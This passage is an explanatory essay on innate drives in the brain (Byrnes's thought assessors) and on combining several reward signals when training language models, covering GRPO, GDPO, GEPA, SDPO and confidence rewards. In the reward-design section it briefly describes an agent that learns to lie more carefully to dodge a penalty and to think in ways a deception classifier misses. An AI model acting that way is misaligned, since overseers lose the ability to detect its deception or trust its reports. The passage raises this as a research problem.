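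People may not need an innate drive to seek approval. An agent that loses food or help whenever others disapprove of it would learn through its critic to avoid disapproval. Byrnes replies that children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He also says he would be more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. These observations make an innate drive plausible, but people who learned to seek approval when it benefited them might keep seeking it when it doesn't. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes adds that a learning program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. This is a good argument that a learner needs some innate reward, but innate responses to food and pain might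 be enough.

### A learner and its teacher

*Two subsystems*, part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that the genome specifies. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, which is code that spells out specific rules. A tax program has rules for which form to attach to a California tax return, and the steering subsystem has rules such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps".

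On this view, a squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning machinery, but their brainstems reward different things. The squirrel's might reward burying nuts, and the person's might reward having high social status.

The steering subsystem needs its own senses. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and the mouse has to run the first time it sees one. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so it cannot connect them to the running response. Mice appear to have a separate bird detector in the brainstem, connected directly to a circuit for running away. In mammals, much of this crude vision takes place in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain.

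Detectors like these make mistakes. One that evolved because of venomous spiders will also respond to centipedes and may miss a spider that sits still. These detectors also cannot respond to language, such as a warning that a spider is nearby.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes's link between the two subsystems is a large set of learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each one forecasts a single reaction of the steering subsystem, such as a flinch, goosebumps or tears. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone puts their number at perhaps hundreds to thousands. He took Patel through the case of a spider, which goes roughly as follows:

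1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a child. The crude visual system detects it, and neurons in the hypothalamus set off a flinch and a negative reward.
2. A predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many parts of the child's world model. Its task is to predict the flinch from whatever was active up to a few seconds earlier.
3. Signals that help with the prediction gain influence, and the others lose it. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be helpful.
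4. Later, someone tells the child that there is a spider on their back. The word activates the same concept, so the predictor's output rises although the child sees nothing.
5. The steering subsystem accepts the forecast and produces the reaction. The child feels a jolt of fear at a sentence.

The crude detector supplies the labels and the world model generalises from them, so nobody has to label the word "spider" as frightening.

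A simplified version of the learning rule brings out a difficulty. Let x be 1 when the spider concept is active and 0 otherwise, let w be its connection to the flinch predictor, and let y be 1 when the crude detector triggers a flinch. The prediction is wx, and the connection changes by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, g\,(y - wx)\,x$$

Here η is the learning rate and g is a gate that turns learning on (1) or off (0). With η at one half and the gate open, three encounters with real spiders raise w from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. When the child then hears the warning, the prediction is 0.875, but no spider is in view, so y is 0. If the gate stays open, one such warning lowers w to 0.44 and a second lowers it to 0.22. The child would soon stop reacting to warnings about spiders behind them, including true ones.

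*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes's fullest account, describes two ways around this. The brain can pause the predictor's learning when attention is on something imagined or remembered, so that the predictor still makes forecasts but learns only from what the person is actually looking at. The steering subsystem can also defer to the forecast and produce the predicted reaction, which leaves no error to correct.

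Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears should not come to fear Taylor Swift. In Byrnes's account, attention prevents this. The crude detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes towards the spider and forces the daydream out of mind, so the person is thinking about the spider by the time the predictor learns.

An ordinary critic can also generalise, and it would learn to avoid cellars where spiders have appeared. But it learns from rewards that have already arrived. If the agent were punished only when it saw a spider, closing its eyes would end the punishment, and it would learn to respond to spiders that way. With thought assessors, believing that a spider is nearby is itself unpleasant, so the critic still treats an unseen spider as bad.

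This arrangement could make fears permanent, since a prediction that confirms itself never turns out wrong. Byrnes therefore lets the steering subsystem override the prediction. In his example, a small child meets a stranger, the brainstem detects an unfamiliar adult and triggers fear, and the predictors learn to expect fear. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, another innate circuit ends the fear. The predictors then receive "relaxed" as the correct answer and update. Byrnes offers this example as practice in thinking about the algorithms and does not insist that children work this way.

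### From spiders to an admired colleague

Geese are a simple social example. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor during those hours, after which the error signal stays at zero permanently. The gosling then has a detector for its own mother, which its genome could not have specified, and an innate circuit can reward it for staying close to whatever triggers that detector.

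People respond to others' feelings as well as their presence. Byrnes begins with innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of moving, which switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A predictor extends this signal to people who are absent. Predictors also learn from a person's own feelings. For example, after someone has been punched in the stomach, a predictor links the thought of a punch to a cringe. The thought of another person being punched overlaps with that thought, so it produces a weaker cringe. Since the first signal indicates that the thought is about someone else, the steering subsystem can treat the cringe as information about that person.

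To distinguish the two, Byrnes proposes at least two predictors for the same bodily reaction. Suppose a worker has a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor learns from what the worker sees and forecasts stress whenever Zoe approaches. The other learns from the worker's sense of their own body. When the worker looks at Zoe, attention to that sense lapses for a fraction of a second, and the second predictor responds instead to how Zoe seems to feel, signaling stress only if she looks stressed.

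An innate circuit could turn this into a reward. A simple formula for what Byrnes sketches is

$$r = a \times f \times p,$$

where p is the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a measures how much seems to be at stake. If a is 2 and p is −1, a friend's misery gives −2, which is compassion, and an enemy's misery gives +2, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces the wish for approval. The circuit responds most strongly to eye contact or to someone saying hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about oneself, so what it mostly rewards is other people's pleasure in oneself. Marblestone's shame would then come from imagining LeCun, an important figure to him, reacting with displeasure to what he had said.

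Byrnes regards the problem, the crude detectors and the predictors as solid. He is fairly confident about the role of attention, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

A brain like this might have mixed motivations in the strict sense. Even if the genome fixes the relative weights of fear and shame, experience determines what triggers each, so no formula written beforehand can rank a dark cellar against an embarrassing interview.

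### The same mechanism in a machine

In machine-learning terms, the system combines hand-written code with several learners that have different targets:

| Part | Hand-written or learned | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Crude detectors and reflexes | Hand-written | None |
| World model | Learned | What the senses will report |
| Thought assessors, one per reaction | Learned | What the reflex code does shortly afterwards |
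| Gates and rules for deferring | Hand-written | None |
| Reward function | Hand-written, but takes the assessors' outputs as inputs | None |
| Critic and policy | Learned | Future reward |

The assessors learn from examples paired with correct answers (supervised learning). They resemble auxiliary tasks, but a designer cannot remove them after training because the reward depends on them.

For the robot in the builder's yard, the jolt sensor is the crude detector. The designer would add a predictor that takes the robot's world model as input and forecasts the jolt alarm, then subtract its forecast from the reward. If the world model connects pictures with language, gravel and the word "ditch" could then also trigger the alarm. The designer would still have to decide when the predictor may learn and when the alarm should rely on its forecast. If the alarm relied on the forecast too readily,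 the robot might permanently avoid anything that once happened to precede a jolt.

Neither Byrnes nor Marblestone describes a working agent with all these parts. The closest example Marblestone mentions is a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to see. An innate detector responds when one object makes another move, and labels the likely cause as a hand. Once the model can recognise hands, it can infer where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to turn towards hands. The model thus uses a crude built-in signal to learn the more abstract concepts of hands and gaze direction, but it attaches no drive to either. Without a complete agent, nobody can measure how much data the mechanism saves, so Marblestone's hunch about fast human learning remains untested.

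### Evidence for many innate teaching signals

The cells in the steering subsystem are unusually varied, as we would expect if evolution built a long list of specific drives and reflexes into it. Siegel (2023), in *High-resolution atlas charts neural neighborhoods for more than 5,300 cell types*, describes a set of mouse-brain atlases that made it possible to compare regions. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Different parts of the cortex mostly repeat the same types.

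Chen and Macosko interpret the deep regions as a biological reward function. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory. The variety of cell types in these regions does not depend on that interpretation. Hongkui Zeng's team, which worked on another of the atlases, had expected the rest of the brain to resemble the cortex and was surprised by the difference, according to The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*. But many cell types need not mean many rewards. Chen and Macosko say the brainstem runs hundreds of routines like swallowing, which requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing.

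Experiments on particular circuits provide more direct evidence. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch and nausea by stimulating specific groups of cells. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals are reunited. This looks like hunger, with company in place of food, and is good evidence that a social need can have its own innate circuit. Chen and Macosko also cite rare cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair or shame. Those cases suggest that complex emotions can start deep in the brain, but they don't show how the thought of a colleague would trigger them.

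A small brain can have many teaching signals. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. This anatomy fits a design with many separate predictors better than one with a single broadcast reward, but it doesn't show whether the compartments learn to predict innate reactions, as thought assessors would. Other brains may not keep their teaching signals so separate, since the 19 monkey neurons that Millidge and colleagues analysed carried mixed signals.

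Songbirds are the closest example of an innate drive attached to something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the memorised song, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a memory that the genome could not have contained, and on who is listening. The bird may also need two rewards at once. Byrnes points out that the part of the brain that produces the song should receive more reward for better singing, while the part that decides whether to practise or look for food should receive more reward for practice when the singing is bad.

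Marblestone treats the bird's comparison of notes as something like a thought assessor. That is reasonable, but song learning is a specialised skill with a narrow target. It does not show that a general mechanism can attach an innate drive to any concept, and feeling ashamed in front of LeCun requires such a mechanism.

Some evidence suggests that people have the crude detectors too. Neuroscience News reported in 2017 that infants show stress reactions to pictures of snakes and spiders. No one has tested whether a predictor in the learning subsystem comes to trigger an innate reaction through a learned concept. Byrnes suggests looking for the signal that indicates another person by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its connections and studying each target in turn. Marblestone told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to say what the next experiment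 should be. In his essay he estimates that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and several years.

### Two disputes about the brain

Byrnes counts the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, among those who would deny the starting assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. In their view, evolution equips the cortex with specialised modules. If one of these already contained a concept of a person or of rank, evolution could connect shame to that concept directly, and the brain would only have to learn that LeCun is an example of it. The puzzle would then be much smaller, though it would remain. Byrnes names the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as someone who explicitly supports a cortex that learns from scratch.

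Another dispute is whether the brain does reinforcement learning. In an exchange under *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes summarises the objections of Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist. Sennesh objects to the implication that reward is something in the environment rather than a signal the brain computes, and to the idea that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes answers that if the brain's algorithms appeared online, everyone in AI would call them reinforcement learning.

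The first objection is largely about wording, and Byrnes's theory already has the brain compute its own rewards. The second has more substance, because an animal with several needs may discount them at different rates, which a single Markov reward without extra memory cannot express. But thought assessors learn from labels and don't maximise anything, so they could exist even if Sennesh were right about how the brain turns rewards into behaviour.

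### Designing a reward function

Byrnes wants to understand innate drives partly so that programmers can give future AI systems better ones. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He proposes one research field that would both study rewards in brains and design rewards for machines. He finds the existing proposals by Silver and Sutton, LeCun and Jeff Hawkins cursory and flawed.

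Current practice partly supports him. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes experts adjusting reward functions by hand until an agent performs well. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. Those reward functions were fairly simple and covered one well-understood activity.

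Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying. In practice, the agent receives the penalty only when someone catches it lying, so the same code also penalises getting caught, and the agent may learn to lie more carefully. A thought assessor might help, because it takes the agent's thoughts as input and could in principle respond to an intention to deceive. Shame seems to work a little like this in people, who can feel it about things nobody will ever discover. But the assessor would be a learned classifier that makes errors, and an agent trained to avoid the penalty might come to think in ways that the classifier misses.

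Even good drives need the right strengths. People differ in how strongly they feel each innate drive, and Byrnes believes that nearly every drive causes serious psychological trouble at either extreme. He would not know how to guess the right strengths in advance and expects designers to need trial and error. Ten drives with five possible strengths each allow about 9.8 million combinations, and testing one properly could mean raising an agent through something like a childhood. Although evolution could test many generations of animals, a designer trying to limit data would have to include the data used to train every discarded agent in the total for the final one.

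Even with more data, testing cannot rule out that an agent will behave well in the test environment but differently outside it. Byrnes imagines an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but none for people. Animals have the same problem when their surroundings change. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate has warmed, the migration and the plants' growth have stopped coinciding. Trial and error also works only if some combination of drive strengths is safe. Byrnes doubts that anyone has yet found a set of drives for which this is true, and he thinks that finding one will take new theory before any tuning can help.

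## Mixed training signals in language models

Companies that train language models have not waited for such a theory. They already reward their models for several things at once.

Developers of language models begin by pretraining a neural network on text, usually trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, which requires some grasp of grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming. The resulting base model can continue a text but often doesn't answer a question properly. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, and then with rewards. During reward training, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward normally arrives only when the answer is finished. Researchers call one finished attempt a rollout.

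For helpfulness and harmlessness, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. As *PRISM* (2026) explains, the reward model's scores then guide reinforcement learning. In maths and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code. Other simple rules check an answer's format or enforce a length limit. These signals can conflict, since a longer answer may be more likely to be correct but exceed the length limit, and the most helpful reply to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful.

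### Sums, averages, rubrics and principles

The usual way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. Developers can also train one copy of the model on each reward and average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = r\,\theta_A + (1-r)\,\theta_B$$

Changing r gives a different compromise without more training, but the model in between may not behave like a mixture of the two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *No Free Lunch* to make models partway between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Developers can also merge specialist models by distillation, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A single model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

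A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular question, each with its own weight. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for the right dose of medicine and 1 for plain language. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 6 out of 9. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a correctness check as a rubric with one item. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used checkable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

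In constitutional AI, developers write down general principles, such as "prefer the answer that is less likely to cause harm", and have another model judge which of two answers follows them better. This comes closer than the other methods to mixed motivations in the strict sense, because nobody writes a formula that ranks helpfulness against harmlessness. But the judging model still settles every conflict, and the weight it implicitly gives each principle is harder to inspect than the weights in a rubric.

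### What normalisation throws away

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards, one for format and one for correctness, and the model writes two answers. The first answer fails on both. If the second passes on format alone, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If it passes on both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The division cancels the difference:

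| The second answer passes on | Totals | Add, then normalise | Normalise each reward, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Format and correctness | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

The last column shows the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues propose in *GDPO* (2026). They also rescale the results over the whole batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the training steps larger. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards information about trade-offs, as with the robot whose total was the same on Monday and Tuesday. GDPO cannot recover all of this information. For example, suppose three answers each have a total of 1, but two pass on one reward and the third passes on the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO separates them, but with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel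 exactly and the signal is still zero.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. They trained both methods for the same number of steps, so any gain came from using the same amount of data better.

- **Using software tools.** With 4,000 training examples and rewards for correctness and format, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO.
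- **Maths.** The rewards were for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, but 91.5% of its answers had been over the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.
- **Programming.** With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods solved about equally many tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long.

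GDPO did not win everywhere. In maths, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five benchmarks with a larger model.

Preference weights worked badly when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. The models quickly learned to write short answers, but their accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the larger model's answers exceeded the length limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

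Normalising every reward separately can also give minor rewards too much influence. If two answers have style scores of 0.50 and 0.51, normalisation turns them into −0.71 and +0.71, the same gap as between a wrong answer and a right one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, reports four failed variants of GDPO and attributes three of the failures to conflicting or diluted rewards. It recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did for length. One of the four variants ran out of memory, so not all the failures are evidence against the method.

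Results with extra rewards were more encouraging for an image generator. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used one reward for following the written request and another for producing images that people tend to like. Training on either alone made the other worse, but GDPO improved both. It also improved how well the images followed the request more than training on that reward alone did in the same number of steps. The simulated robot experiments lacked a similar comparison between learning one objective alone and learning it alongside another. The result comes from a single image model, but it suggests that a second reward can sometimes help an agent learn the first.

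### Feedback in words

A failed test gives a model one number, while the error message may name the line that caused the failure. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use such messages to improve a model's written instructions, or prompt, without changing the model's parameters:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, favouring prompts that get the best score on some of the validation questions. (This borrows the idea of a Pareto front.)
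2. The model uses the prompt on a few training questions. The program records its reasoning, its score and any feedback in words, such as an error message or a criterion it failed to meet.
3. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, the program tests it on the full validation set and adds it to the pool.

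One task required two searches to answer a question. The original prompt asked only for a search query. The improved prompt explained that the second search should cover what the first had missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task and raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task and reached 48.9. GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training questions to reach its best results. GRPO did better on AIME, however, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. On two of the other tasks, GRPO had little effect, changing the score by about one point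 after 24,000 rollouts.

Later results are mixed. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduced full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants did better in seven of ten comparisons. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, and the result comes from one optimisation run. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make a model endorse people's actions about as often as other people would, but after about 8,000 evaluations GEPA had found no prompt better than the original.

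Feedback in words can also change the model itself. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a critique to get a better second attempt from the model, then trains the model to produce that answer the first time. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second attempt. Their method, SDPO, gives the model the feedback f and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer y to the question x:

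$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. If the feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.08, that token gets a signal of −2.3, while tokens unrelated to the mistake get almost none. GRPO would penalise every token in the answer equally.

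On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many rollouts to match GRPO's final score. But Adhinarta and colleagues noticed that the models had been trained and tested on the same problems, with only some of the test cases held back. When they repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing, SDPO's advantage did not carry over to the unseen problems. There, GRPO improved three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO changed them by −2.5, −0.5 and −9.9. SDPO did learn the training problems faster at first, but GRPO overtook it on two of the three models after about 160 steps.

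One possible reason is that a model given the solution can answer without expressing doubt. Training the model to imitate its own confident answers then makes it less likely to write things like "wait" and check its work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing such expressions too much can substantially harm reasoning, even when all the training answers are correct.

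### Confidence as a reward

A model can also learn without feedback from outside. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for its own confidence, an intrinsic reward. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token, pₜ, and a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

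$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, giving each token a probability of 0.25 would produce a reward of 0. Giving one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each would raise the reward to 0.43, and giving one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each would raise it to 2.08.

Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. The researchers trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, once with each method. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% with Intuitor and to 82.6% with GRPO. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%. Intuitor did not need the 7,500 correct answers, but it used as many rollouts per problem as GRPO.

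Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards generally improved base models' performance for about 20 training steps, mainly by teaching them to follow instructions, and then reduced it, in some cases to below its starting level. Instruction-tuned models gained little.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this happens because rewards of this kind strengthen whatever the model already prefers. If a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time and B 40%, and training rewards the most common answer, the model will eventually always give A. Its accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100% if A is right, and falls from 40% to zero if B is right. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only three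 cases.

He and colleagues tried five such rewards with many settings, and performance eventually declined in nearly every run. When they rewarded the most common answer, even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Surprisingly, models trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did not. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without much effect on other problems.

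Combining two internal rewards can delay the failure. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for confidence and for agreement between its answers, normalising the two rewards separately as in GDPO. Rewarding only confidence led the model to write short, repetitive answers. Rewarding only agreement led to long answers that mostly reached the same conclusion, right or wrong, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps. With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200 but collapsed by step 260. Adding a penalty on large changes to a few influential tokens kept accuracy at 89% of its peak at step 340.

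This supports the earlier argument for using several imperfect measures instead of one. However, Joarder and colleagues ran each version only once, and the two rewards were not enough without the penalty.

### What earlier training had already paid for

The largest gain in Zhao and colleagues' experiments shows how much these methods depend on pretraining. A base model with 1.5 billion parameters got 0.2% of the GSM8K problems right, often because it just repeated itself. After training with Intuitor, which rewards confidence, it got 71.1%, compared with 74.7% after training with correct answers. A reward for confidence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have known how to do most of these problems.

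He et al. found something similar with 32 problems chosen so that the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. Rewarding those answers still improved its results on other maths problems, where its most common answer was more often right.

| Method | Saving on the new task | What the model must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 1,839–7,051 rollouts per task instead of 24,000 | Diagnose a mistake and follow detailed instructions |
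| SDPO | A quarter of the rollouts, but on problems it had practised | Connect an error message with the part of its answer that caused it |
| Intuitor | 7,500 correct answers, but no rollouts | Be more confident when it is right |

The saving can disappear when a model lacks the necessary ability. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the smallest model from an older family. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the maths score of a base model without instruction tuning fell to zero within 20 steps of SDPO training. Confidence rewards follow a different pattern because they mainly teach a base model to follow instructions, which an instruction-tuned model has already learned.

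GEPA and SDPO pursue the same goal as GRPO but receive more information about each failure, so these savings don't come from having more motives either. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by averaging SDPO's signals into a single number per answer. This version still beat GRPO, though only on problems the model had practised, so the feedback helped even as one number.

Like free exploration, pretraining can serve many tasks, and some of what a model learns afterwards can be reused too. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, by 9 points without further optimisation. But the figure of a few thousand rollouts applies only to a model that has already learned to read, reason and follow instructions. A system that had to learn those things from its own rollouts would need far more.

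## Do richer motives explain why humans learn from little?

A child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads in pretraining. Marblestone's hunch, as he told Patel, is that the brain's many specific training signals are a large part of the reason. These signals include rewards and loss functions, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The idea is easier to test as a set of premises:

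1. People reach broad competence on less data than machines.
2. Architecture, learning rule and prior knowledge do not account for the gap.
3. Evolution gave the brain many specific rewards and loss functions.
4. Signals of this kind reduce the data a learner needs.

If all four are true, an artificial system with similar signals should learn from less data. Marblestone is more tentative. He allows that the human brain's architecture may also be special, and only asks whether different loss functions could make learning more efficient. He looks to loss functions partly because, as he argues in his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has hardly explored training signals.

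### Words heard and words read

By age five, children process grammar much as adults do and have heard about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A model trained on a trillion words is trained on 20,000 times as many. But the model also learns law, chemistry and programming, so comparing a single skill that both learn, such as grammar, is fairer. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, makes this comparison possible by limiting models to 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller track.

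One of its main tests has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults get close to 90%. So a model trained on twice as many words as a five-year-old has encountered comes fairly close to people on ordinary grammar.

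Models do much worse on some rarer constructions that linguists often cite as evidence that children have innate knowledge of grammar. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. GPT-2, an older design, did barely better than chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words.

These word counts understate how much the models read, because the models go through the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes, so a model in the larger track can see a billion words, 20 times what the child hears. But the child also gets sights, sounds and replies that a word count leaves out.

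Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the latest results for the 10-million-word track in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The leading entry in September 2026 averaged 42.25 over nine measures of language ability and resemblance to people. The ten entries they compare scored 67% to 73% on the sentence pairs, below GPT-BERT's 81%, though Bazin and colleagues warn that differences in scoring make such comparisons difficult. On questions about everyday physical actions, the entries scored 36% to 41%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. With so little text, models evidently learn almost nothing about how objects behave, which children can learn by handling them.

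The first premise is therefore true of models trained from scratch, but the gap for everyday grammar is far smaller than a factor of 20,000.

### New games

The comparison with humans looks different for AI systems that have already learned a great deal. When Chollet (2026) introduced the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By mid-November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had a perfect score, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%.

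Every game can be solved by some people, but not necessarily by most. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tests behind the human baseline. People had one attempt at each game they saw, and ARC Prize counted a game as solvable if at least two of them beat it. On the 25 published games, participants won 146 of 342 attempts, or 43%. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat another. The baseline for each level counts only the people who completed it, so a model has to match players who succeeded.

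ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions. Companies train such models to predict text and then use mixed rewards like those in the previous section. They don't give the models human drives such as hunger, shame or a fear of spiders, so these drives can't be necessary for learning a new game quickly.

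Marblestone's idea could still explain how people reach that stage with so much less data. The gap to explain is now in the total data a learner takes in from the start of its life, rather than in the data it needs to learn one more task.

### Thirty hours of driving

Byrnes uses driving to illustrate the difference between brains and machines. A person needs little instruction and about 30 hours of practice. Teaching a machine to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

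This comparison sets a single learner's practice time against the cost of inventing a method, and the two are in different units. In a reply to Byrnes, Miller adds that the 30 hours leave out most of what makes a person quick to learn. Learners bring eyesight and motor control that evolution refined, along with years of everyday experience. They also drive on roads that people have repeatedly redesigned for human drivers. Miller accepts that reward functions affect data efficiency but doesn't think they are the main reason for this gap.

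A 17-year-old has been awake for nearly 100,000 hours, so 30 hours of driving practice is about 0.03% of the experience they bring to a first driving test. Many learners spent some of the other hours in a passenger seat, watching someone drive.

Miller gives two cases in which learning fails for reasons unrelated to motives. A blind person can't learn to drive safely on today's roads, and an immigrant who speaks no English can't pass the British theory test without first learning English or Welsh. These cases show that sight, language and the design of the roads matter a great deal, but they can't show that motives don't matter, because neither person has unusual motives or a worse reward function.

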